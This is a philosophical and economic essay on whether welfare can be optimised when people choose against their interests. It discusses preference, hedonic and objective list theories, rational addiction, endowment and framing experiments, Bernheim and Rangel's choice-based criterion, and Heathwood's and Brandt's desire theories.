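# Can human welfare be optimised when people choose against their own interests?

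## Welfare, preference and choice: the terms of the problem

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Governments, doctors and advisers try to increase it, and much of welfare economics consists of methods for ranking policies by how much welfare they produce. To do this, they need some way to tell what is good for other people, and they usually look at what those people choose. But people make mistakes, give in to temptation, act out of spite and give things up for others, and some have learned to want little because little was available to them. Whether anyone can still optimise human welfare depends on what makes a life go well and on how reliably people choose what is good for them.

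### Three terms and one case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains welfare as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting something else. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, illustrates the difference by noting that access to clean water generally causes people to be better off, but a theory of welfare has to explain what being better off consists in. Welfare also differs from moral goodness. Even if a gift to charity is morally good, whether giving it was good for the giver remains an open question.

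A preference is a person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". People can rank things that make no difference to their own lives, such as the results of a distant election. A choice is the option a person picks, which an observer could record.

An experiment with office snacks shows how welfare, preference and choice can diverge. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered workers a free snack for delivery a week later, from a menu that ran from apples to Mars bars. They independently varied when the workers chose (after lunch or in the late afternoon) and when the snack would arrive. For any delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. Economists would call the time of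 choosing a "context", meaning a feature of the situation that affects the choice but seems irrelevant to welfare.

A worker filling in a form to choose a snack for next Tuesday ticks "Mars bar" at four o'clock, but would have ticked "apple" at two. Her choice is the tick on the form. Her preference is how she ranks the two snacks for next Tuesday. Perhaps she ranks the apple first and ticked the Mars bar only because she was hungry, or perhaps she has no settled ranking. An observer cannot tell which from the form alone. Her welfare depends on how the snack affects her life, through the pleasure it gives her and its small effect on her health. If she is fit and would enjoy the Mars bar a great deal, the choice she made when hungry may have been the better one for her. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make a similar point about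 the experiment. They argue that the time of day is no good reason to choose differently, but that this does not settle which snack is the more rational choice.

Economists came to treat welfare, preference and choice as one for practical reasons. Heathwood recounts in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that in 1920 A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist of states of consciousness but wanted to measure it in money, which he saw he could do only indirectly, through people's desires. Later economists kept this measure but dropped the states of consciousness, and so came to define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. That definition leads easily to consumer sovereignty, the principle that a person's choices determine what is better for that person.

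A more modest position holds that satisfied preferences are evidence of welfare but do not constitute it. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes these two views and attributes the evidential one to Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) refuse to equate welfare with preference satisfaction because people's preferences are not always self-interested, and because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

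### Three families of theory

Most philosophers follow Parfit (1984) in sorting accounts of welfare into three families, a scheme he set out in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. One of his examples, about deception that is never discovered, separates all three.

On preference theories, which Parfit calls desire-fulfilment theories, the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils his desires. In the standard form, a desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person hears of it. If a man strongly wants his friends not to deceive him, but they deceive him anyway, he is worse off even if he never finds out. Parfit would count only desires about the person's own life. Otherwise, if a man once met a sick stranger and wished her well, her recovery would make his life go better without his knowledge, which Parfit finds implausible.

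Hedonic theories hold that the best life is the happiest one. On this view, the deceived man loses nothing so long as his experience stays the same. Economists have a related notion, experienced utility, which is the quality of experience at each moment, added up over time. Parfit doubts that all pleasures have a feeling in common (he compares quenching a thirst with reading a tragedy) and suggests that they are pleasures because people want them while they are having them. His suggestion brings hedonic theories closer to preference theories.

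According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and that the bad things might include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty. A list theorist and a preference theorist can agree that a deceived man is worse off but disagree about why. The preference theorist thinks deception is bad for him because he does not want it, while the list theorist thinks people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

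The scheme is now standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader classification. Parfit himself did not choose one of the theories. He ended with a composite view, on which a person's good lies in having such things as knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. Either part alone, on this view, might have little or no value.

### Ways of choosing against one's own welfare

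Several kinds of cases raise problems for using choice as a guide to welfare, and the problems are not all the same.

- Error: in an example of Heathwood's, a man eats a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries.
- Weakness of will: a woman who has decided to stop smoking, and still thinks the decision right, lights a cigarette.
- Deliberate self-harm or spite: a boy whose mother has forbidden him a nightclub holds a gun to his own head to get back at her, in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.
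- Self-sacrifice: a daughter gives up a career she loves to nurse her father.
- Custom or hardship: a young man raised in a monastery, offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, stays a monk because he has no conception of the alternatives.
- Choices that are sensible for each and bad for all: every fisherman takes a few more fish, and the stock collapses.

In the first two cases the chooser would probably disown the choice, the man once he knew about the allergy and the woman straight away. An adviser who corrected them could claim to be acting on their behalf. But the boy and the daughter may each be doing exactly what they most want to do. Heathwood presents Mark Overvold's argument that cases like the daughter's are a serious problem for anyone who equates welfare with informed choice. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and against the agent's best interest. If whatever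 a person knowingly and willingly picks is best for her, no act can meet all three conditions, so self-sacrifice is impossible.

The monk's case is the hardest to classify. His choice may reflect an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to restricted options or to custom, and it is unclear whether he is mistaken about anything.

The fishermen differ from the other cases because none of them misjudges his own welfare. Each does what is best for himself, and the result is worse for everyone. According to a British Academy memoir, Parfit wrote about such situations before *Reasons and Persons*, in an essay for the T. H. Green Prize. All the fishermen would prefer the outcome of joint restraint to the collapse, so an optimiser could condemn the result by appealing to their own preferences. The remedy is an agreement or a rule, and the case gives no reason to revise any theory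 of welfare.

Which choices count as bad also depends on the theory. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but, knowing this, prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. Most list theorists would say he is wasting his life, but a preference theorist may have to accept that this is the best life for him.

### The dilemma

Call any agent that ranks options by a measure of welfare and picks the highest an optimiser. It might be a planner, a government, an adviser or a machine. Call the measure its target. The difficulty can then take the form of an argument:

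1. Anyone who sets out to make people's lives go as well as possible needs a target.
2. The target must answer to the people concerned: what counts as better for them has to depend on their own attitudes or experience.
3. People sometimes choose against their own welfare.
4. So a target that follows their choices in every case does not track their welfare.
5. A target that overrides their choices in some cases is no longer theirs.

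Every target either always follows people's choices or overrides some of them. So if the premises are true, no target both tracks welfare and is accountable to the people whose welfare is at stake.

The second premise has considerable support outside philosophy. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, held that in deciding what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The third premise rests on the cases above. Five views of how choice relates to welfare each offer a solution to the problem, and they differ in which premise they reject.

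- Some hold that people's choices settle what is good for them, and reject premise 3. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a welfare criterion that never overrules choice, and Bernheim describes their framework as one that defines welfare directly by choice. Where a person's choices conflict, someone who takes this line can decline to rank the options and need not say that the person chose wrongly.
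- Others hold that welfare is getting what one really wants. They reject premise 5, because what a person really wants is still hers even when she chooses something else. Many behavioural economists practise a version of this called preference purification: they work out what a person would have preferred without errors of reasoning, and treat that as her welfare.
- Those who identify welfare with how life feels also reject premise 5, on a different ground. The feelings belong to the person, whatever she chose and whatever she wanted.
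- Objective list theorists reject premise 2. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the sake of a balanced diet. The child really wants the chocolate and really would enjoy it, and has made no mistake that the parent could claim to be correcting. A list theorist can say that the diet is better for the child all the same.
- A fifth group holds that being free to choose matters more than choosing well, and rejects premise 1. On Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion, for instance, it is good for people to have more options to choose from, and nobody has to judge what they pick. Dostoevsky's Underground Man, who insists on his right to want what harms him, is the extreme case.

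None of the five challenges premise 4 directly, though someone who treats choice as evidence might call it too strong for practical purposes, since choices could track welfare well enough in most markets, most of the time. That reply is reasonable for the price of bread but less useful for the boy with the gun, where choice fails as evidence when it matters most. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, goes further and denies that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones, which would count against the second view as well as the first.

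### What "coherent" can mean

People who doubt that welfare can be optimised often say that the target is incoherent. The charge can mean at least three things.

A target is consistent if it implies no contradiction. Preference theories face a puzzle about a person who wants only to be badly off because he loathes himself. If he gets his wish, these theories seem to imply that he is well off, which means that he has not got it.

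A target is determinate if it ranks the options and someone can find out how it ranks them. Infante and colleagues report an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which students put a money value on a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums. Others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The gap looks irrational, but the experiment does not show whether the choosers' figure is too low or the sellers' too high. An economist who always used the selling price would have a consistent ranking but no reason to believe that it ranked options by welfare. Asking people how happy they are may not help much, since the weight they give to each part of their lives depends on what they are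 attending to at the time.

A target is stable if pursuing it does not change it. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would be glad of whichever he chose. If we judge the evenings only by the preferences he would have after choosing, each is better than the other. Parfit removes this contradiction by comparing his preferences in both cases. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play is better. But what he prefers still depends on what he does.

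Heathwood imagines an offer from a billionaire. You would move to a city that does not appeal to you, with friends and a career you do not want, and take a pill that would gradually make you want all of it. More of your desires would then be fulfilled than in your present life. Heathwood suspects that very few people with a decent life would even consider accepting. If they are right to refuse, an optimiser cannot measure welfare just by counting fulfilled desires, because it could raise the count by changing what people desire.

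### Having a target and enforcing it

Even if a target passes all three tests, it does not follow that anyone may impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on welfare notes that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications. Someone could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still believe that nobody may interfere with another adult's life for that adult's own good. On some readings, this is close to John Stuart Mill's position. Infante and colleagues likewise examine how to measure welfare without assuming that governments ought to maximise it. They point out that Hausman endorses preference purification as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudges, which steer people towards an option by changing how the options are presented.

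Premise 5 concerns whose standard defines the target, not whether people may be made to meet it. A person might agree that an adviser is exactly right about her welfare and still object to being made to follow the advice.

In practice the two questions are harder to separate, because someone often has to arrange the options. Infante and colleagues discuss an example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler about the director of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. If their choices depend on where she puts the food, she cannot simply give them what they would have chosen on their own. She will influence them whether or not she has a target, so a target is useful to her. But this does not establish which target is right, or whether she may go further and take the cakes off the counter.

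## The view that people's choices settle what is good for them

A cafeteria director who believed in consumer sovereignty could tell what was good for her customers by watching what they took, without a theory of welfare. If a person's choices settle what is better for that person, nobody chooses against their own welfare, and premise 3 of the dilemma is false.

Standard welfare economics relies on something close to this view. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) describe the practice in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*. Economists assume that a person's choices follow a single ranking that is complete and transitive (if she ranks A over B and B over C, she ranks A over C). They represent this ranking, which they call her revealed preference, with a utility function, and treat the function as a measure of her welfare.

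### Why defer to the chooser

One argument for this view is that people usually know more about their own circumstances than an adviser does. The office worker who ticks "Mars bar" knows whether she has slept badly and whether she is going running that evening, while an adviser sees only a tick on a form. She will also eat what she chooses, so she has every reason to choose well. This is a good argument for presuming that she has chosen well, but it does not make her choice the standard of what is good for her, since an adviser sometimes knows more about what matters, as a doctor might about the man with the cherry allergy.

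A second argument is that anyone who says a person chose wrongly needs some other measure of her good, and people disagree about what that measure should be. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish two ways to understand revealed preference. The first holds that choices matter because they reveal a person's true objectives, which invites an argument about what those objectives are whenever her behaviour is odd. The second, which they adopt, holds that choices guide the economist "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". An economist who takes the second view can evaluate a policy without first settling any dispute about psychology.

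The third argument is that apparent self-harm may be a trade-off the observer has missed. A man who keeps smoking after his doctor warns him may have weighed the years he expects to lose against the relief he gets every day. The doctor counts only the years because she can't measure the relief.

### Addiction as a rational plan

Becker and Murphy (1988) make the boldest use of the trade-off argument in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They claim that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational, in the sense that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time.

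In their model, a smoker's utility at any moment depends on how much he smokes (c), on what else he consumes (y), and on a stock of past smoking (S), which they call consumption capital. In the simplest case, smoking adds to the stock and its effects wear off at a rate δ:

dS/dt = c − δS

Given his budget, he picks the path of smoking that maximises his utility over a life of length T, where σ measures how heavily he discounts the future:

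U = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

For a harmful good like cigarettes, the stock works in two ways. It lowers his later utility and earnings. The smoker takes this into account, so that the full price of a cigarette to him is the shop price plus the money value of the future harm. But the stock also raises the extra utility he gets from one more cigarette. Becker and Murphy define a person as potentially addicted if smoking more now leads him to smoke more later. With quadratic utility and earnings functions, this happens exactly when

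(σ + 2δ) · α_cS > −α_SS

Here α_cS is the amount by which past smoking raises the value of another cigarette, and −α_SS is the rate at which the harm from each further unit of stock grows. So people are more prone to harmful addictions if they care little about the future or if the effects of past smoking fade quickly for them.

If the feedback is strong enough, there is a tipping point, a level of the stock at which the smoker smokes just enough to replace what wears off. Slightly above that level he smokes more than this, so both the stock and his smoking grow, while slightly below it he drifts towards giving up. A temporary shock can therefore have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy suggest that a soldier under stress in Vietnam could build up enough of a stock to stay addicted after coming home. They also use the feedback to explain why people end strong addictions abruptly.

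Some critics complained that the theory portrays addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that preventing them from consuming would make them unhappier still. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* points out that, on this model, a government should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm that addicts do to other people. Second-hand smoke could justify a tax on cigarettes, but damage to the smoker's own lungs could not.

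The main objection is that many addicts do not behave like people carrying out a plan. They want to stop, fail, and look for ways to control themselves, as the philosopher Jon Elster has argued against theories of this kind. The model can explain why a smoker would pay for treatment that wears down the effects of past smoking faster. But it gives him no reason to hand his cigarettes to a friend and tell the friend not to return them, because if his future choices are part of the same plan as his present ones, he gains nothing by restricting them. Rival accounts, which Becker and Murphy are aware of, make better sense of this precaution. In Thomas Schelling's, for example, different personalities compete for control of one person's behaviour.

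Another problem is that Becker and Murphy place no upper limit on σ, the rate at which a rational person may discount the future. They themselves ask whether someone who largely neglects the future should count as rational. A twenty-year-old who gives almost no weight to his fifties, and smokes accordingly, may be carrying out his plan perfectly. But it is hard to see how his purchases of cigarettes could show whether his impatience at twenty should be the standard for judging how well his whole life goes. Evidence that smokers look ahead, for instance by cutting down when a state announces a future tax rise, would not settle this either, because a person can look ahead and still smoke more than he thinks he should.

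A defender of consumer sovereignty need not accept the theory of rational addiction, since that theory concerns an unusually difficult class of choices. But another problem arises with much more ordinary choices.

### When choices change with the context

In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

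The two versions describe the same programmes, yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the second. No student answered both versions, but if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

The experiment is limited evidence about welfare. As Lecouteux and Mitrouchev note, the question was hypothetical and nothing depended on the answers. It was also about the lives of imaginary strangers, so the answers reveal little about what was good for the students themselves.

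The mug experiment avoids both problems. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups: sellers, who already had a mug; choosers, who could take either a mug or money; and buyers, who said whether they would pay each of a series of prices for a mug. The buyers' median valuation was $2.87, close to the choosers' $3.12 and far below the sellers' $7.12. When the experimenters repeated the exercise with 117 students at another university and left the price tags on the mugs, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

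Confusion about the rules probably does not explain the gap between sellers and choosers. In related experiments, Kahneman and colleagues first had students trade tokens with a fixed cash value and then ordinary goods such as mugs and pens. The students made 91% of the expected number of trades in tokens but, on average, only 31% in goods.

A similar pattern appears when no money changes hands. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Knetsch in which 56% of students offered a free choice between a mug and a bar of chocolate took the mug. Among students who started with a mug and could swap it for chocolate, 89% kept the mug, while only 10% of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug.

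Researchers disagree about the cause. Kahneman and colleagues think that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, so giving up a mug feels worse than failing to get one. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, argue that results like Knetsch's do not support this explanation. The dispute may not matter very much for consumer sovereignty, because even if a detail of the procedure produces the pattern, people's choices vary with that detail and an economist still has to decide which choices to follow.

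### Two principles that come apart

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use a formal framework to make the difficulty precise. They ask which properties of each option influence the person's choice and which matter to how good the option is for him. A property that influences the choice but doesn't matter to how good the option is for him is part of the context. In their example, a politician called Smith has centrist policies and a team of supporters who artificially raise his visibility on social media. A voter responds to both the policies and the visibility, but only the policies matter to how good an option Smith is for the voter, so Smith's visibility is part of the context.

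The economist decides which properties are relevant, and the voter could disagree. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the list of these properties is the theorist's own representation of the problem.

Write C_γ for the person's choices in context γ, and ≻_γ for the ranking of options by how good they are for her in that context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev set out four principles:

- Choice context-independence: she makes the same choices in every context (C_γ = C_γ′ for all γ and γ′).
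- Normative individualism: x can be better for her than y only if she would choose x over y in at least one context, and x must be better if she would choose it over y in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for her is the same in every context (≻_γ = ≻_γ′ for all γ and γ′).
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, what is better for her is whatever she chooses there (C_γ = ≻_γ for all γ).

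The first is an assumption about behaviour, and the other three are about the relation between behaviour and welfare.

If choice context-independence holds and normative individualism is correct, a person who picks x over y once would do so in every context, so x is better for her in every context. Consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence both follow. An economist who believed that people choose consistently could accept all four principles without asking which of them her conclusions depended on.

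Now suppose that her choices do vary:

1. In context γ she chooses x over y, and in context γ′ she chooses y over x.
2. By consumer sovereignty, x is better for her in γ, and y is better for her in γ′.
3. By normative context-independence, whatever is better for her in γ is also better for her in γ′.
4. So in γ′, x is better for her than y and y is better for her than x, which is impossible.

Someone who accepts step 1 has to give up either consumer sovereignty or normative context-independence. Normative individualism does not help decide which. The person choosing picks each option in some contexts but neither in all of them, so either option could be better for her, but neither has to be.

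Giving up normative context-independence means that a mug can be better for a student than $5 while she owns it, and worse than $5 if she does not. An optimiser then has no single ranking to use. Robert Sugden accepts this, and his opportunity criterion measures people's options instead of their welfare. Giving up consumer sovereignty means that some of her choices are mistakes, which is the starting point for preference purification.

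In *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (2022), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that the second route is less secure than it looks. To purify preferences, an economist has to assume that a person's welfare ranking stays the same across contexts, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev see limited justification for this when her behaviour changes. They call the argument an impossibility result, but conclude only that it "might be impossible" to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent behaviour. That caution seems about right, because the four steps show that the two principles conflict when choices vary, but not that normative context-independence is false. Someone could have a stable ranking that her choices fail to express, though the economist would need evidence of it from a source other than those choices.

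A defender of consumer sovereignty might deny that ownership is part of the context. Perhaps parting with a mug hurts, in which case "keeping my mug" and "getting a mug" are different options, and the student has not reversed herself. This may well be right in some cases. But if economists redescribe the options this way every time a choice changes, they will never find two choices between the same options, and then, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, past choices would provide little guidance for any new decision.

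### Counting only the choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel propose to keep what is consistent in a person's choices and draw no conclusion from the rest. This requires separating the options from the circumstances of choosing, which they call ancillary conditions. They suggest asking what would change if someone else chose for the person. If a planner gives her a red car or a green one, the colour means the same whoever chooses, so it belongs to the description of the car. The time when she decides concerns her as the chooser, so it is an ancillary condition. For the office worker, her hunger when the snack arrives would be part of the option, while the time when she fills in the form would be an ancillary condition.

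They then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation, written P*. Roughly, x P* y means that a person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y from the same pair, P* does not rank them.

This relation need not be transitive. Suppose someone always picks x over y and always picks y over z. She picks x when offered all three, but sometimes picks z when offered only x and z. Then x P* y and y P* z both hold, but x P* z does not.

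But P* never runs in a circle. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and offer her all three options. She cannot choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. Yet Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something from every finite menu, so the circle is impossible. The same reasoning rules out longer circles, so every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option on the menu beats.

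Bernheim and Rangel also show that no criterion can make finer distinctions than P* without overruling some choice. If a criterion ranked x above y although the person sometimes chose y when x was available, it would imply that she chose wrongly on those occasions. They can therefore claim to have preserved the authority of choice, but P* leaves some pairs of options unranked.

The median values students gave the mug show how large the gap can be. They come from different groups, but suppose one person, Ana, values a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and cash, and at $7.12 once she owns it.

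| Sum of money on offer | If Ana does not own the mug | If Ana owns the mug | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $3.12 | She takes the mug | She keeps the mug | The mug is better |
| Between $3.12 and $7.12 | She takes the money | She keeps the mug | None |
| Above $7.12 | She takes the money | She takes the money | The money is better |

Under ordinary revealed preference, the answer at $5 would depend on the context in which someone observed Ana. Bernheim and Rangel give no answer at that price. They regard this as an honest report of what her choices establish, and their premises support that view.

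### What an optimiser can do with an incomplete ranking

An optimiser can still refuse to take Ana's mug in exchange for $2 and advise her to accept $8. It can also put bounds on the value of a policy. If a thousand people have valuations like Ana's, a scheme to give each of them a mug is worth between $3,120 and $7,120. The scheme is worthwhile at a cost of $2,000 and wasteful at $8,000, but if the cost falls between the two bounds, people's choices do not settle whether it is worthwhile.

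This is less useful when the gap is wider. Bernheim and Rangel show that when anomalies are small, an economist can come close to the right criterion by ignoring them. That is reassuring for many everyday purchases, but some of the largest gaps concern the most important things. Kahneman and colleagues cite Thaler's finding that people demanded ten to a hundred times as much to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove an identical risk. A planner deciding how much to spend on road safety would get very little help from a range that wide.

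An optimiser that treats unranked options as ties and picks between them at random can leave a person worse off by her own standard. Suppose that Ana always prefers more money to less, but does not rank a mug against either $6 or $4. If the optimiser treats both pairs as ties, it may swap her $6 for the mug and then the mug for $4, leaving her with $2 less. The two pairs cannot both be true ties, since a mug exactly as good for her as $6 would be better than $4. The optimiser can prevent this loss by recording what Ana started with and rejecting any series of swaps that leaves her with something she would never choose over it. This rule does not determine whether the mug is better for her than $6.

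Bernheim and Rangel allow a second response, which is to discard some choices as poor guides to welfare and apply P* to the rest. Their candidates include choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, and most people would probably agree to discard those. But suppose someone chooses y over x a day in advance, then switches to x when the moment arrives. One economist might discard the later choice as a lapse of self-control, while another might discard the earlier one, believing that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot resolve this disagreement. An economist who resolves it is using some further idea of what is good for the person, which consumer sovereignty was supposed to make unnecessary.

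The optimiser could also leave the decision to Ana. This respects her and may be the best policy for other reasons. But someone still has to decide whether to hand her the mug before asking about the $5, and if her valuations are as described, that person's decision determines the outcome. Under consumer sovereignty, whichever outcome followed would count as good for her, so the view gives the person arranging the choice no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other.

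P* has a further limitation, because people can choose consistently and still be mistaken. The young man raised in the monastery might choose to stay regardless of how the question was worded or when it was asked. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would then rank staying unambiguously above leaving. But the criterion relies on the choices he actually makes, so if he would choose to leave once he understood what life outside was like, its ranking may be wrong.

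## The view that welfare is getting what one really wants

If a young monk would leave the monastery once he understood life outside, perhaps he does not really want to stay. Those who think welfare is getting what one really wants can overrule a choice by the chooser's own standard, but they disagree about what that standard is. Some use the desires people actually have and add up how well these are satisfied over a whole life. Others first correct those desires by asking what people would want if they knew more or reasoned better.

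### Adding up actual desires

A theory built on actual desires has to explain how people can want things that are bad for them. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, tries to show that even a very simple version can do this. It counts only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Someone who wants to switch on a CD player only to hear a band gains nothing from switching it on if the speakers are broken. For basic desires, the rules are:

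- Getting what one desires is good in itself, and failing to get it is bad in itself.
- The stronger the desire, the greater the good or the harm.
- The welfare in a life is the sum of all these goods and harms.

The person also has to still want the thing when he gets it. If a man wants fame today but has stopped caring about it by the time he becomes famous tomorrow, he gains nothing.

Suppose a thirsty walker wants to drink from a river and does not know that it is polluted. On this theory, quenching her thirst is good in itself but bad all things considered, because her life will go worse if she drinks than if she waits. Invented figures show how both can be true. We can rate the strength of each desire from 0 to 10 and multiply it by the number of hours for which she has the desire and either gets or lacks what she wants. The walker wants to be free of thirst with a strength of 6, and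 she is two hours from the nearest tap. If she drinks from the river, she will be free of thirst for those two hours and then ill for ten, wanting the nausea to stop with a strength of 8. If she waits for the tap, she will spend the same ten hours doing things she wants to do with a strength of 3.

| | First two hours | Next ten hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drinks from the river | +12 | −80 | −68 |
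| She waits for the tap | −12 | +30 | +18 |

Drinking leaves her 24 points better off than waiting after two hours, but 86 points worse off after twelve. Heathwood supports the first judgment by comparing only the early part of the two lives, before any illness sets in, and most people would agree that the walker who drank is having the better time. The second judgment explains why drinking was a mistake. Neither judgment depends on what she would have wanted if she had known about the pollution. Similarly, a man who skips the dentist because he dreads the drill gets what he wants today but then has months of toothache.

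Desires that advertisers create are a harder test. Suppose a man watches late-night television and comes to want a vacuum-powered haircutting machine. If he loses interest when it arrives, he gains nothing, because the desire did not last. If he can afford it and stays pleased with it, the theory implies that he is better off, and Heathwood thinks this is correct. Someone might object that the man never really wanted the machine. Heathwood replies that he can make sense of an inauthentic desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires, and the sum already takes such conflicts into account. This reply works for the man, but it is less convincing for the monk, whose desires may agree with one another because a single upbringing produced them all.

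Some desires seem bad for people even when satisfying them leads to no frustration. A terrorist who wants above all to make children suffer, and succeeds, has high welfare on this view. Heathwood accepts this, and points out that we are outraged partly because it is unjust for such a person to do so well. He also accepts that Rawls's grass-counter may have high welfare. In his view, we hesitate to say so because we also judge lives by their virtue, dignity and achievement, and we want more than welfare for the people we love. This is persuasive about the terrorist but less so about the grass-counter, because parents who hoped for something better for him would probably say they were thinking of his own good.

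Even so, he believes this simple theory is probably false. It counts desires about things remote from a person's own life, like the wish that a sick stranger will recover, and he thinks that is a better objection than any based on bad desires.

### Wanting something and being disposed to get it

In an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man is disposed to turn on any radio he notices is off, though he does not want to hear anything. If a desire is just a disposition to act, he satisfies a desire each time he turns a radio on, and his welfare should go up.

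Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, responds by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, and she most wants whatever she would choose. In the other sense, she wants something only if it attracts her, so that she looks forward to it with at least some enthusiasm. In this second sense, people often do things they have no desire to do. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction counts towards welfare, so the man gains nothing from his radios.

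The distinction helps such theories allow for self-sacrifice, which Overvold thought they could not do. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You claim to be full and let your friend have it. You crave it all evening, but would make the same choice again. If choice reveals what you want most, giving the slice away was best for you and you sacrificed nothing. But if only attraction counts, giving it away left you worse off. The daughter who gives up her career to nurse her father may likewise be choosing what appeals to her less. But Heathwood does not exclude desires just because they are altruistic. If she warmly wants to be with her father and would feel wretched at work, nursing him may be better for her as well as for him.

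Similarly, a man who gives up smoking spends a month craving cigarettes and resisting. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, so a theory that counted such desires would imply that he had a good month. He would say that the month was awful and that he put up with it for his health. Heathwood adds that if the man died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off if he had kept smoking.

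One might object that this view leaves out beings who pursue goals without any feeling. A chess player who feels nothing but aims to win seems better off if it wins. Heathwood suspects that people who think so are imagining someone like Spock in *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A being that truly did not mind losing would be like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and he does not think that winning would benefit it. Readers who think that achieving a goal matters apart from any feeling about it will not find this convincing.

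A more practical difficulty is measurement. Economists like the behavioural sense of desire because choices reveal behavioural desires, whereas people can choose things that do not attract them. Heathwood replies that being easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare true. He is right, but an optimiser who accepts his theory gives up the best source of data. On his theory, the snack's value to the office worker depends on how much she will want it while she is eating it next Tuesday, and on how far it helps or hinders her other desires later. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen similarly claim that the relevant preferences are those people will have when the consequences arrive. Her tick on the form is only a forecast of those preferences, and she may make it when she is in a quite different state.

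### Correcting desires before counting them

A more common approach is to ask what the walker would want if she knew about the pollution. Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if he had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. So although Harsanyi made a person's own preferences the ultimate criterion of that person's good, he did not think that every choice showed what was good for the person making it. His theory of social welfare also excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, though Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi thought that satisfying them did the person no good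 or only that society should ignore the benefit.

Harsanyi's definition does not explain how information would change what someone wants. Richard Brandt described such a process in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and called it cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the times when they could affect her desires, while nobody praises, blames or pressures her. The desires that survive are the rational ones. For example, a student who wants to be a surgeon because her parents always admired surgeons would repeatedly picture the training, the night shifts and the operations, and see whether she still wanted the job.

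An advantage of Brandt's test is that it does not assume what people ought to want. But it can misclassify desires as rational or irrational. A fear acquired in childhood might survive any number of facts because it is deeply rooted, and the test would then count it as rational. And a person who vividly pictured digestion before every meal might lose her appetite, which would not show that eating was bad for her.

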